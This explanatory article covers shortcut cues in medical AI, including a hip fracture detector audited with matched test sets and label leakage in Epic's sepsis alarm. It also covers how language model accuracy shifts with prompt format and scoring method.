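A classifier that used only the process variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the patient traits and 0.78 for the image. Adding the image to the process variables did not improve the prediction.

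Blood tests show the same pattern. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and compared two ways of predicting who would be alive three years later. One used a test's result, and the other used its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of that kind. For 174 kinds of test, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing did better than the result for 118 of them, or 68%. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm, because doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night. (The sepsis alarm in the next section drew on doctors' orders in a similar way.)

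A developer can leave the time out of a laboratory record because it has its own column, but the traces of the scanner in an X-ray are in the same pixels as the bone. Badgeley and colleagues therefore changed which patients were in the test instead of changing the images.

### How matching cancels a cue

The team built each matched test set as follows:

1. Choose the variables to match on, such as age, recent falls and scanner.
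2. Keep all 207 fracture images from the ordinary test set.
3. Measure how much each one differs from each of the 5,763 images without a fracture. The team used Gower's method, which scores the difference on each variable from 0 (the same) to 1 (as different as possible) and averages the scores.
4. For each fracture image, take the most similar fracture-free image that is still available.
5. Run the unchanged detector on the selected images.

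Suppose 80 of 100 fracture patients had their X-ray on the emergency department's scanner, but 300 of 1,000 patients without a fracture did. By the formula in the previous section, a program that recognises only the scanner gets an AUC of 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ 2, or 0.75. If an auditor then matches each fracture patient with a fracture-free patient imaged on the same scanner, each group has 80 patients on the emergency scanner, and the AUC falls to 0.5. The program still gives that scanner's images higher scores, but equal numbers of patients with and without a fracture now get those scores.

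The results for the Mount Sinai detector are below. The last two columns come from the study's 2018 preprint by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues.

| Test set | Images | AUC | Fractures caught | Fracture-free images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,970 | 0.78 | 74% | 74% |
| Fracture-free images picked at random | 416 | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
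| Matched on all five patient traits | 416 | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Matched on patient traits and process variables | 411 | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

With everything matched, the detector did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The random set rules out the smaller sample as the cause. All five sets contain the same 207 fractures, and the detector caught about three quarters of them each time, so the difference was in the false alarms. When patients without a fracture resembled the fracture patients in their traits and how the hospital had handled them, the detector reported a fracture in 128 of their 204 images.

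An auditor who had matched only on age and sex, which are often the only patient traits in a dataset, would have passed this detector. Patient traits may not account for all of the drop to 0.67, because matching on symptoms also happened to even out the odds of fracture between the two main scanners.

Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the detector had predicted fractures indirectly, through the matched variables. That seems right for most of its performance, but when they added the image to a model that already had both the patient traits and the process variables, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The image must have contained something the model could not get from the records, either a faint sign of the fracture or a cue that nobody had recorded.

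### A detector that passed

The team ran the same test on a detector from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) had reported an AUC of 0.994 for this detector. Gale and one of his colleagues also co-authored the matching study. In the team's test, the AUC was 0.99 both with fracture-free images picked at random and with fully matched ones (confidence interval for the matched images, 0.98 to 1.0).

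The two detectors differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show which differences mattered. Gale and colleagues trained theirs on 45,492 images, about 12% of them with fractures. That is roughly 5,500 fractures, compared with 572 at Mount Sinai. A radiologist checked the doubtful labels, whereas at Mount Sinai a program inferred the labels from written reports. Gale and colleagues also used a separate network to find the neck of the femur, where these fractures occur, and crop the X-ray to a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image around it. Cropping may have helped by removing text and metal tokens at the edge of the film, though it would have left the scanner's other traces.

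Gale's data had fewer variables to match on, and those variables were more weakly linked to fracture even before matching. An important variable was probably missing. A later audit, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), notes that the Adelaide data did not include the exact scanner models. In New York, the scanner was the easiest cue to detect.

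Even so, there are good reasons to believe the result. At Mount Sinai, where the process variables were more strongly linked with fracture, those variables alone reached an AUC of only 0.89. To reach 0.99 without using the bone's appearance, a detector would need a cue that separates fractured from unfractured hips almost perfectly, as the image source did in some Covid-19 datasets. Such a cue is unlikely here, because all of Gale's test images came from one hospital's emergency department. In the audit, the detector also reached an AUC of 0.980 on 81 images from Stanford, where quirks of the Adelaide scanners would have been little help.

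The detector passed this test but had two problems that matching on scanners and symptoms would not have revealed. At the threshold chosen in advance, it caught 95.5% of fractures in Adelaide but only 75.0% at Stanford, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues said would make it clinically unusable there. They had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to catch more than 95% there. In Adelaide, the detector was also wrong in half of the few cases with Paget's disease or severe hip deformities, compared with 2.5% of cases overall.

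### Limits of matched test sets

An auditor can match patients only on information that was recorded. At Mount Sinai, the department was missing for about a third of the images, and the team had to treat "missing" as a category. Unrecorded information also made the results of a larger study harder to interpret. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect Covid-19 from voice and cough recordings of 67,842 people. Most had taken a Covid test because they had symptoms, so symptoms were much more closely tied to infection among them than in the general population. The best model's AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619 after matching on age, gender and symptoms. The remaining 0.119 above chance might come from a sound specific to Covid-19, or from something nobody recorded, such as background noise or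 unreported symptoms. The researchers attribute at least some of it to unrecorded factors.

Matching also discards most of the data. The strictest hip set used 204 of the 5,763 fracture-free images, and its 411 images came from only 186 patients and six of the 11 scanners. Images of the same patient are not independent, so the reported interval is probably too narrow. The more variables an auditor matches on, the harder it is to find a close match for each patient. Badgeley and colleagues checked their sets by counting the variables that still had a statistically significant association with fracture, and the count fell as they matched on more variables. But significance is harder to reach in a small sample, so the size of the remaining differences is a better check.

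Matched cases may also be harder to read for legitimate reasons. The average age was 67 in the random set and about 75 in the matched ones, and an old, worn hip can be hard for anyone to read. In the Adelaide audit, the radiologists' AUC was 0.998 for patients aged 61 to 80 and 0.967 for those over 80, and the AUC of the detector in that audit also fell slightly, from 0.999 to 0.988. An effect of that size couldn't explain the drop from 0.77 to 0.52 here. Where the drop is smaller, an auditor could ask radiologists to read the same matched images. If the detector's accuracy falls and theirs doesn't, harder images are probably not the cause.

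An auditor can also match on too much. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*, a paper on delirium after surgery, explains that matching on something closely tied to the factor under study makes the two groups alike in that factor too, which hides its effect. For instance, if an auditor matched hip patients on a doctor's note that one leg looked shortened, the test would lose some of the most obvious fractures or pair them with very unusual healthy hips.

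Matching stops a cue from helping the model, but the model still uses it, and this can lower its score. For example, a detector might add 10 points for a fracture and 20 points for the emergency scanner. Among patients from the same scanner, it always scores the fractured hip higher. But in a matched set with 80 of 100 patients in each group on the emergency scanner, a healthy emergency patient (20 points) outscores a fracture patient from the other scanner (10 points). This happens in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of the pairs, so the AUC is 0.84 even though the detector can recognise every fracture. Calculating the AUC separately within groups of similar patients avoids this problem. Coppock and colleagues did so and found about 0.62 throughout, so mixing the groups did not cause their low score. The hip detector's AUC of 0.52 comes from comparing all the matched patients with one another, so it may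 understate how well the detector could find fractures on a single scanner.

For the same reason, a matched score does not predict accuracy at a new site, where some of the cues may still help the model. Coppock's team built a separate test set to resemble the general population, in which symptoms do help predict infection. The audio model scored 0.733 on that set, while a model that used only reported symptoms, age and gender scored 0.757. Combining the two gave 0.787, so the recordings added only 0.03 to the score from a short questionnaire.

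### Counting the same facts twice

Doctors who use a detector usually already know the patient's age, symptoms and history. If the detector has picked up the same facts from the image, the doctors can end up counting them twice.

Suppose 10% of patients with hip pain have a fracture, which is odds of 1 to 9, and learning that a patient has fallen triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The detector then gives that patient a high score, which would normally triple the odds again. If the score is high because of a crack in the bone, the doctor should raise the estimate. But if it is high only because the image came from the scanner that the hospital uses for people who have fallen, the score adds no information and the probability is still 25%. A doctor who treats it as new evidence would wrongly arrive at odds of 9 to 9, or 50%.

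Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with naive Bayes, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Combining the detector's score with the patient traits this way gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the traits together. Adding the process variables raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.91. Both losses are small, and the simulated doctor still did better with the detector than with the patient traits alone (0.79). But if double counting raises many estimates from 25% to 50%, many more patients may get further scans even though the AUC hardly changes.

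Real radiologists seem to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. In the model that best described their judgements, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information and also gave it too little weight. Giving it too little weight partly offsets the error of treating it as independent, but it also wastes good predictions. In this experiment, the AI's information could overlap with the radiologist's simply because both came from the same X-ray, so the study is evidence that radiologists neglect overlap, but it does not show how much harm a shortcut does.

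Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving the model the patient's details as explicit inputs, so that it can show how much of the predicted risk comes from the image and how much from the details. A doctor who already knows the details could then discount their share. Badgeley and colleagues also argue that a detector working without a doctor can benefit from using patient and process variables, even if nobody knows it uses them. This benefit depends on the hospital's routines staying the same. At a hospital that X-rays every hip on one scanner, the Mount Sinai detector would lose one of its main cues.

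## A sepsis alarm that drew on doctors' own suspicions

The hip fracture detector picked up traces in the image of how staff had handled a patient. An alarm that runs on electronic health records gets that information directly, because the records include what doctors have ordered. The best-documented example is an alarm for sepsis, in which a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are vague, and doctors often cannot tell sepsis from an ordinary infection until it is advanced.

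Epic Systems sells medical records software that serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score, here from 0 to 100. Its inputs included antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested setting the threshold between five and eight.

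Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At a threshold of six, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was right.

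Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic labelled its training cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides used different definitions.

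Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. But the threshold does not affect the AUC, and the one they used, six, was within Epic's recommended range. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Identifying them would be a real benefit, since they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, but the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients.

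The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A low AUC at a new hospital may therefore reflect harder cases rather than a missing cue, and comparing hospitals cannot show which explanation is right.

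### Scoring the alarm before doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the alarm flagged sepsis that doctors did not already suspect. They took the model's highest score before a cut-off in each of 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and varied only the cut-off. The latest cut-off was the patient's discharge, and the next was when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The earliest was the first sign that a doctor was planning treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (lactate rises when organs are under strain).

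Suppose a doctor orders a lactate test at 1:00 and antibiotics at 1:30, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:00. If the score first reaches six at 1:45, the alarm comes 15 minutes before the patient meets the criteria but 45 minutes after the doctor began to act. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, as in this example, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
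|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, 5% of the alerts were right, about what a hospital would get by choosing patients at random, since 4.9% had sepsis. The same scores had an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted the whole stay, but that included scores calculated after the patient already had sepsis, so it is weak evidence that the model can give early warning.

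### Label leakage

Kamran and colleagues suspect *label leakage*, in which an input reveals the answer because it comes from someone who already knows or suspects it. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that predict what will happen during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes that staff finalise only after the patient leaves. One such code is brain death, which some models used to predict death in hospital. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a different leak, caused by how developers cut up the records. If they take sepsis patients' records only up to the onset and other patients' records up to discharge, events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, indicate that the patient did not have sepsis.

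A model that relies on discharge codes fails visibly when a hospital switches it on, because the codes do not exist yet. Reliance on antibiotic orders is harder to catch. The orders are in the live record at the new hospital and still predict sepsis there, so the model can keep scoring well in ordinary tests. But an alarm prompted by an antibiotic order comes too late to help the doctor who wrote that order. For an early warning system, the order is a shortcut, much as a chest drain is for a detector of collapsed lungs. The Boston study in the previous section found a similar signal in the hour of a blood test, but an antibiotic order is a more direct sign of what the doctor suspects.

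### Less suspicion or less data

Cutting off a record before treatment removes the doctor's orders, but it also leaves the model with less information about a disease at an earlier stage. Sepsis cases had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria for sepsis. Even an alarm that ignored doctors' suspicions would probably do worse on the shortened records.

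Using each patient's highest score may also lower the AUC. A sepsis patient whose record stops an hour or two after arrival has only a few scores, while a patient without sepsis may have several days of them, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the scores were independent random numbers, a sepsis patient with 10 scores would have a higher peak than a non-sepsis patient with 40 in only 20% of comparisons, giving an AUC of 0.20. Scores for the same patient are usually similar, so the real effect would be much smaller, but it could help explain why the AUC fell slightly below 0.5.

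Kamran and colleagues used two checks to separate these explanations. They divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began, and compared the two earlier cut-offs within each group. The model did worse before treatment in all five, though the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. They also built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

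| Model | AUC before the criteria were met | AUC before any sign of treatment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline model lost 0.09 under the same early cut-off and scoring method. On this comparison, the harder task could account for about three fifths of the Epic model's drop, and the Epic model's use of doctors' orders for the remaining 0.06. This split is rough because the two models differ in more than their use of orders. The baseline may also reflect some clinical suspicion, for instance if nurses record observations differently for patients they are worried about.

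The results for individual orders are harder to interpret. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture order, the AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before the fluids order. It was 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (culture or lactate) and 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). Diagnostic orders tended to come earlier, so the model had less other data before them. The lower AUCs could reflect this as well as a greater reliance on diagnostic orders.

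The audit is therefore better evidence about the alarm's usefulness than about its dependence on any one input. Before treatment began, the alarm ranked Michigan's patients no better than chance, whatever inputs it was using. The audit doesn't show how much the antibiotic input raised the scores, because an early cut-off also removes any later fever or fall in blood pressure. A removal test on the record as it stood after the antibiotic order would measure this directly. In a logistic regression, the test requires little more than the weight on that input. Epic said in 2021 that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, so a hospital could probably have run this test.

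The signs of treatment are also imperfect evidence of what doctors thought, because doctors may order fluids or a lactate test for reasons other than sepsis. The cut-off then comes too early and excludes alerts raised before doctors suspected sepsis.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, and it adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, according to company documents that the health news outlet STAT obtained for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

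Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. They repeated the timing audit by counting only scores generated before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| Health system | AUC before the criteria were met | AUC before doctors acted | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts right at that score |
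|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The model's AUC fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers moved the cut-off to the doctors' first order. At Michigan, its AUC before doctors acted was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the original model in the 2024 audit, but the two studies used different patients and definitions of sepsis. The software also kept calculating the original model's scores in the background for the patients in the new study, which allows a fairer comparison. Version 2 did better in all four systems, both before the criteria were met and before doctors acted.

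It is less clear whether the model has stopped using doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues write that the original probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotics as a predictor, and that the revision addressed such concerns. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the new version's inputs still include medication records. A removal test would show how much the model depends on those records.

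The thresholds are a more immediate problem for a hospital about to adopt the model. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Neither mistake would have changed the AUC. The thresholds differed even though every health system had tuned the model to its own patients, so a hospital that tunes the model still has to choose its own threshold.

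Version 2 also depends on a blood count, a standard laboratory test. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if the result is not back, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, so the AUCs in the table do not include them. These patients made up 9.8% of the sepsis cases at Emory but 30.1% at Michigan. Like creatinine in a kidney model, a blood count is a legitimate input, but the model gives no usable warning for patients whose results come too late.

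Wong and colleagues think the AUC varied partly because sepsis that begins outside the hospital is easier to predict. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while most at Michigan and Oregon began later in the stay. A hospital with many complex inpatients should expect results closer to Michigan's.

### When the label is made of doctors' orders

In another test of version 2, Dutta and colleagues ran a *silent trial* at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals based in Boston. In a silent trial, a model scores live patients at the new site, but nobody who treats them sees the output. The trial covered 198,494 encounters and used a version of the model trained on the group's own data. The researchers evaluated the model against three common definitions of sepsis, then checked whether the AUC fell when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered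 cultures or antibiotics.

| Definition | What sets the time of onset | AUC | Drop before cultures or antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | A culture or antibiotics | 0.89 | None |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health monitoring | A culture, antibiotics or organ dysfunction | 0.85 | None |
| SEP-1, for judging hospital quality | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 0.94 | Small |

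The definitions largely explain the pattern in the last column. Under Sepsis-3, the onset is the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the ordinary analysis already leaves out later scores. Moving the cut-off there changes almost nothing, however much the model relies on the order. Much the same is true of the Adult Sepsis Event. SEP-1 is the only definition that sets the onset without using cultures or antibiotics, and the only one under which the AUC fell.

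Sepsis-3 does not use lactate to set the time of onset, so the first lactate order allows a real test. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before that order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the model's average precision, which summarises across all thresholds the share of alerts that are right, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model had only lost a useful cue, both figures should have fallen.

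A change in which patients were counted would explain both the lower AUC and the higher precision. Doctors measure lactate in patients who look ill, so if the analysis left out people who never had the test, those who remained were sicker and more alike. Such patients are harder to rank, which lowers the AUC, but more of them have sepsis, which raises precision. If an alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 16% of its alerts are correct when 3% of patients have sepsis, and 51% are correct when 15% do. The figures for patients whom triage nurses had marked as needing immediate care fit this explanation. Of these patients, 18% had sepsis, and the model had an AUC of 0.74 and an average precision of 0.34, close to the results before the lactate order.

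Dutta and colleagues concluded that performance did not degrade significantly under any of the definitions when they counted only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. A drop of 0.14 is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, although a change in the patients may account for most of it. Comparing scores from before and after the lactate order in the same patients would help show whether it does.

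The mix of patients also affects the overall AUC. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and many of these patients were easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Like the pneumonia detector's pooled score, the higher figure depends heavily on comparisons that a doctor on a ward never has to make.

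Labels based on treatment also miss the patients an alarm could help most, those with sepsis whom doctors haven't treated. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors treat 80 of them. An alarm that flags 60 of the treated patients and ten of the untreated ones has caught 70 of the 100 cases. A study using this label would report that the alarm caught 60 of 80 cases and would count the other ten alerts as false alarms. The label can also make a model look more accurate than it is if the model has learned which patients doctors tend to treat for infection.

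An alarm already in use can affect which patients are labeled as having sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who would otherwise have had neither, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case that the alarm predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since staff in all four systems could see the alerts. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The silent trial avoided this problem. If physicians reviewed patients' charts, which Wong and colleagues call the criterion standard, the label would depend less on orders, but the notes in those charts could still reflect whether the treating doctors had suspected sepsis.

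### One score per stay, or every score

These studies mostly give each stay a single score, the highest before the cut-off. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much this choice matters. They ran version 2 silently on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, without tuning it to local patients. With one score per stay, its AUC was 0.86, within the range of the four tuned systems. When they tested at every hour of each stay whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

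The hourly method compares patients only with others who are still in the hospital at that hour. Half of the patients without sepsis had left within five hours, so the later comparisons were among people ill enough to stay. Scoring once per stay also leaves out false alarms that sound long before a patient develops sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring once per stay makes the model look better than it is in doctors' experience, though the hourly figure also depends on choices such as the eight-hour window. The gap between the methods was wider at Tufts than in the four-system study, which may partly reflect the lack of tuning. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window.

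Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours so that staff don't start ignoring them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress the later alert that would have mattered. An auditor therefore needs to test the model with the alert settings the hospital will use.

### Epic's case for the alarm

Epic has also argued that the alarm helps patients, whatever its AUC. Epic (2021) cited an independent randomised study in the emergency department at MetroHealth. According to MetroHealth, patients whose doctors and pharmacists could see the original model's warnings got antibiotics sooner, and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital, than patients who received usual care.

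This is compatible with the poor result in the timing audit. A warning that arrives after the doctor has ordered a lactate test and before anyone has ordered antibiotics gives the doctor little new information, but it may still speed up treatment. The benefit would then depend on how a hospital responds to alerts, which may be quite different elsewhere. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, by Burgin and colleagues, in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

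In 2026, a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for its sepsis model. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that the four-system validation had since tested the current one. The company added that it also advises hospitals to validate and customise the tools locally, which was the review's main recommendation. The reply is fair for version 2, but it offers little reassurance to hospitals still running the original.

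### A model that kept its accuracy

Some sepsis models have transferred to new hospitals without retraining. Sepsis Watch is a neural network that follows a patient's record over time. Duke University trained it on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.882 and 0.943 in two earlier tests at Duke. These results are not fully comparable with those for Epic's original model, because the Ohio study covered only the first 36 hours after patients arrived at an emergency department, where sepsis seems easier to predict.

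The result shows that the model does not rely heavily on anything specific to Duke, but it may still rely on a cue that hospitals share, such as the antibiotics doctors give when they suspect sepsis. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, lists medications among the inputs and defines sepsis partly by a blood culture order. The study counted scores until the patient met all the criteria, which could be some time after the culture was ordered. Repeating the timing audit with the Ohio data would show how much of the accuracy remains before doctors act.

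Regular use also complicates retraining. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes the model's introduction at Duke, notes that its alerts may prompt doctors to treat patients who never develop sepsis. If developers retrain the model on those records, it may learn from the effects of its own alerts. The same could happen to Epic's version 2 if a hospital tunes it on records from years when the original version was issuing alerts.

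Even a model that keeps its AUC may need a different threshold at each site. When Valan and colleagues set the thresholds so that one alert in five was right, Sepsis Watch caught 76% of cases at the largest Ohio department but 27% at a standalone one. The standalone department had the highest AUC of the four, but sepsis was probably rarer there, so the threshold had to be stricter to keep false alarms down. The researchers recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line staff check whether the flagged patients need a review.

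## Language models whose scores change with the format of the prompt

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, called its *prompt*. A company that uses one writes part of every prompt itself, whereas a hospital's sepsis alarm runs on records that staff were already keeping. If the company wants the model to sort customer complaints, it has to decide how to word the instruction, whether to put "Complaint:" or "COMPLAINT -" in front of each one, and what form the answer should take. These choices make up the *wrapper* around the task. The people who tested the model probably used a different wrapper, so moving the model to a new setting probably changes the wrapper too.

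A model's answers can depend on a colon in the prompt, even though the colon has no bearing on what a complaint is about. The colon isn't a shortcut, because it doesn't predict the right answer. This dependence is easier to test than most of those in medical images, because an auditor can swap one punctuation mark for another without changing anything else in the input.

### Searching for the best and worst formats

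*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool that measures how much a model's scores change with the format of the prompt. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. It generates new formats by changing the capitalisation of labels, the numbering of lists, the separators and the characters between fields, using common values for each. The labels keep the same words, so the formats should all mean the same thing. The researchers also kept the worked examples and their order fixed.

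They then measured the *spread*:

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread saves most of this cost by concentrating on the formats most likely to be the best or the worst:

1. Keep an estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is.
2. Draw a plausible accuracy at random from each estimate, and pick the format with the highest draw.
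3. Run that format on a small batch of new questions and update its estimate.
4. Halfway through the budget, start picking the format with the lowest draw instead.

With 51,200 answers, this procedure's estimate came within one percentage point of the true spread. An even split of the same total, with 160 answers per format, gave an estimate that was off by four points.

Across 53 classification tasks, several models and ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest gap that Sclar and colleagues highlight is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Some of their other comparisons found even larger gaps, including this one, in which the two formats differ only in their separators:

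| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| `passage:[text]` new line `answer:[text]` | 4.3% |
| `passage [text]` new line `answer [text]` | 82.6% |

The task was to sort short passages into four types of stereotype, so random guessing would score about 25%, far above 4.3%. Perhaps the colon made the model more likely to output a label that was rarely correct, regardless of the passage. On another task, adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%.

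It is hard to predict how a change in format will affect accuracy. If small edits had gradual effects, two edits in a row would often move accuracy in the same direction. Sclar and colleagues found that this happened only about a third of the time, as often as it would by chance. A format that suits one model also may not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. A company that compares two models using a single prompt format could therefore choose the wrong one.

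The researchers also found that a classifier reading a model's internal numbers could tell ten formats apart with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks they examined. Format was thus another cue that was always available but mattered much more on some tasks than on others, since the spread in scores across formats varied greatly.

### Model or scoring rule

These results depended heavily on how answers were scored. When Sclar and colleagues required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least five points. When they instead scored the valid answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 11% did.

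Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods account for much of the sensitivity to prompts that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates that varied the instructions and the form of the answer. They scored the answers first with conventional automatic rules and then with another language model as judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and asked it whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

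The largest change was for Gemma-2, an open model from Google, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 under the conventional rule to 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring rule compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. This can misjudge a model that would normally begin with a phrase such as "The answer is", because the probability of a bare "B" as the first word may be a poor guide to the answer it would have given. For open questions, the rule extracts the answer from the model's text and can miss a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

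The stability does not seem to come from the judge itself. A judge from a different company gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. On a set of mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognises equivalent expressions produced rankings about as stable as the judge's.

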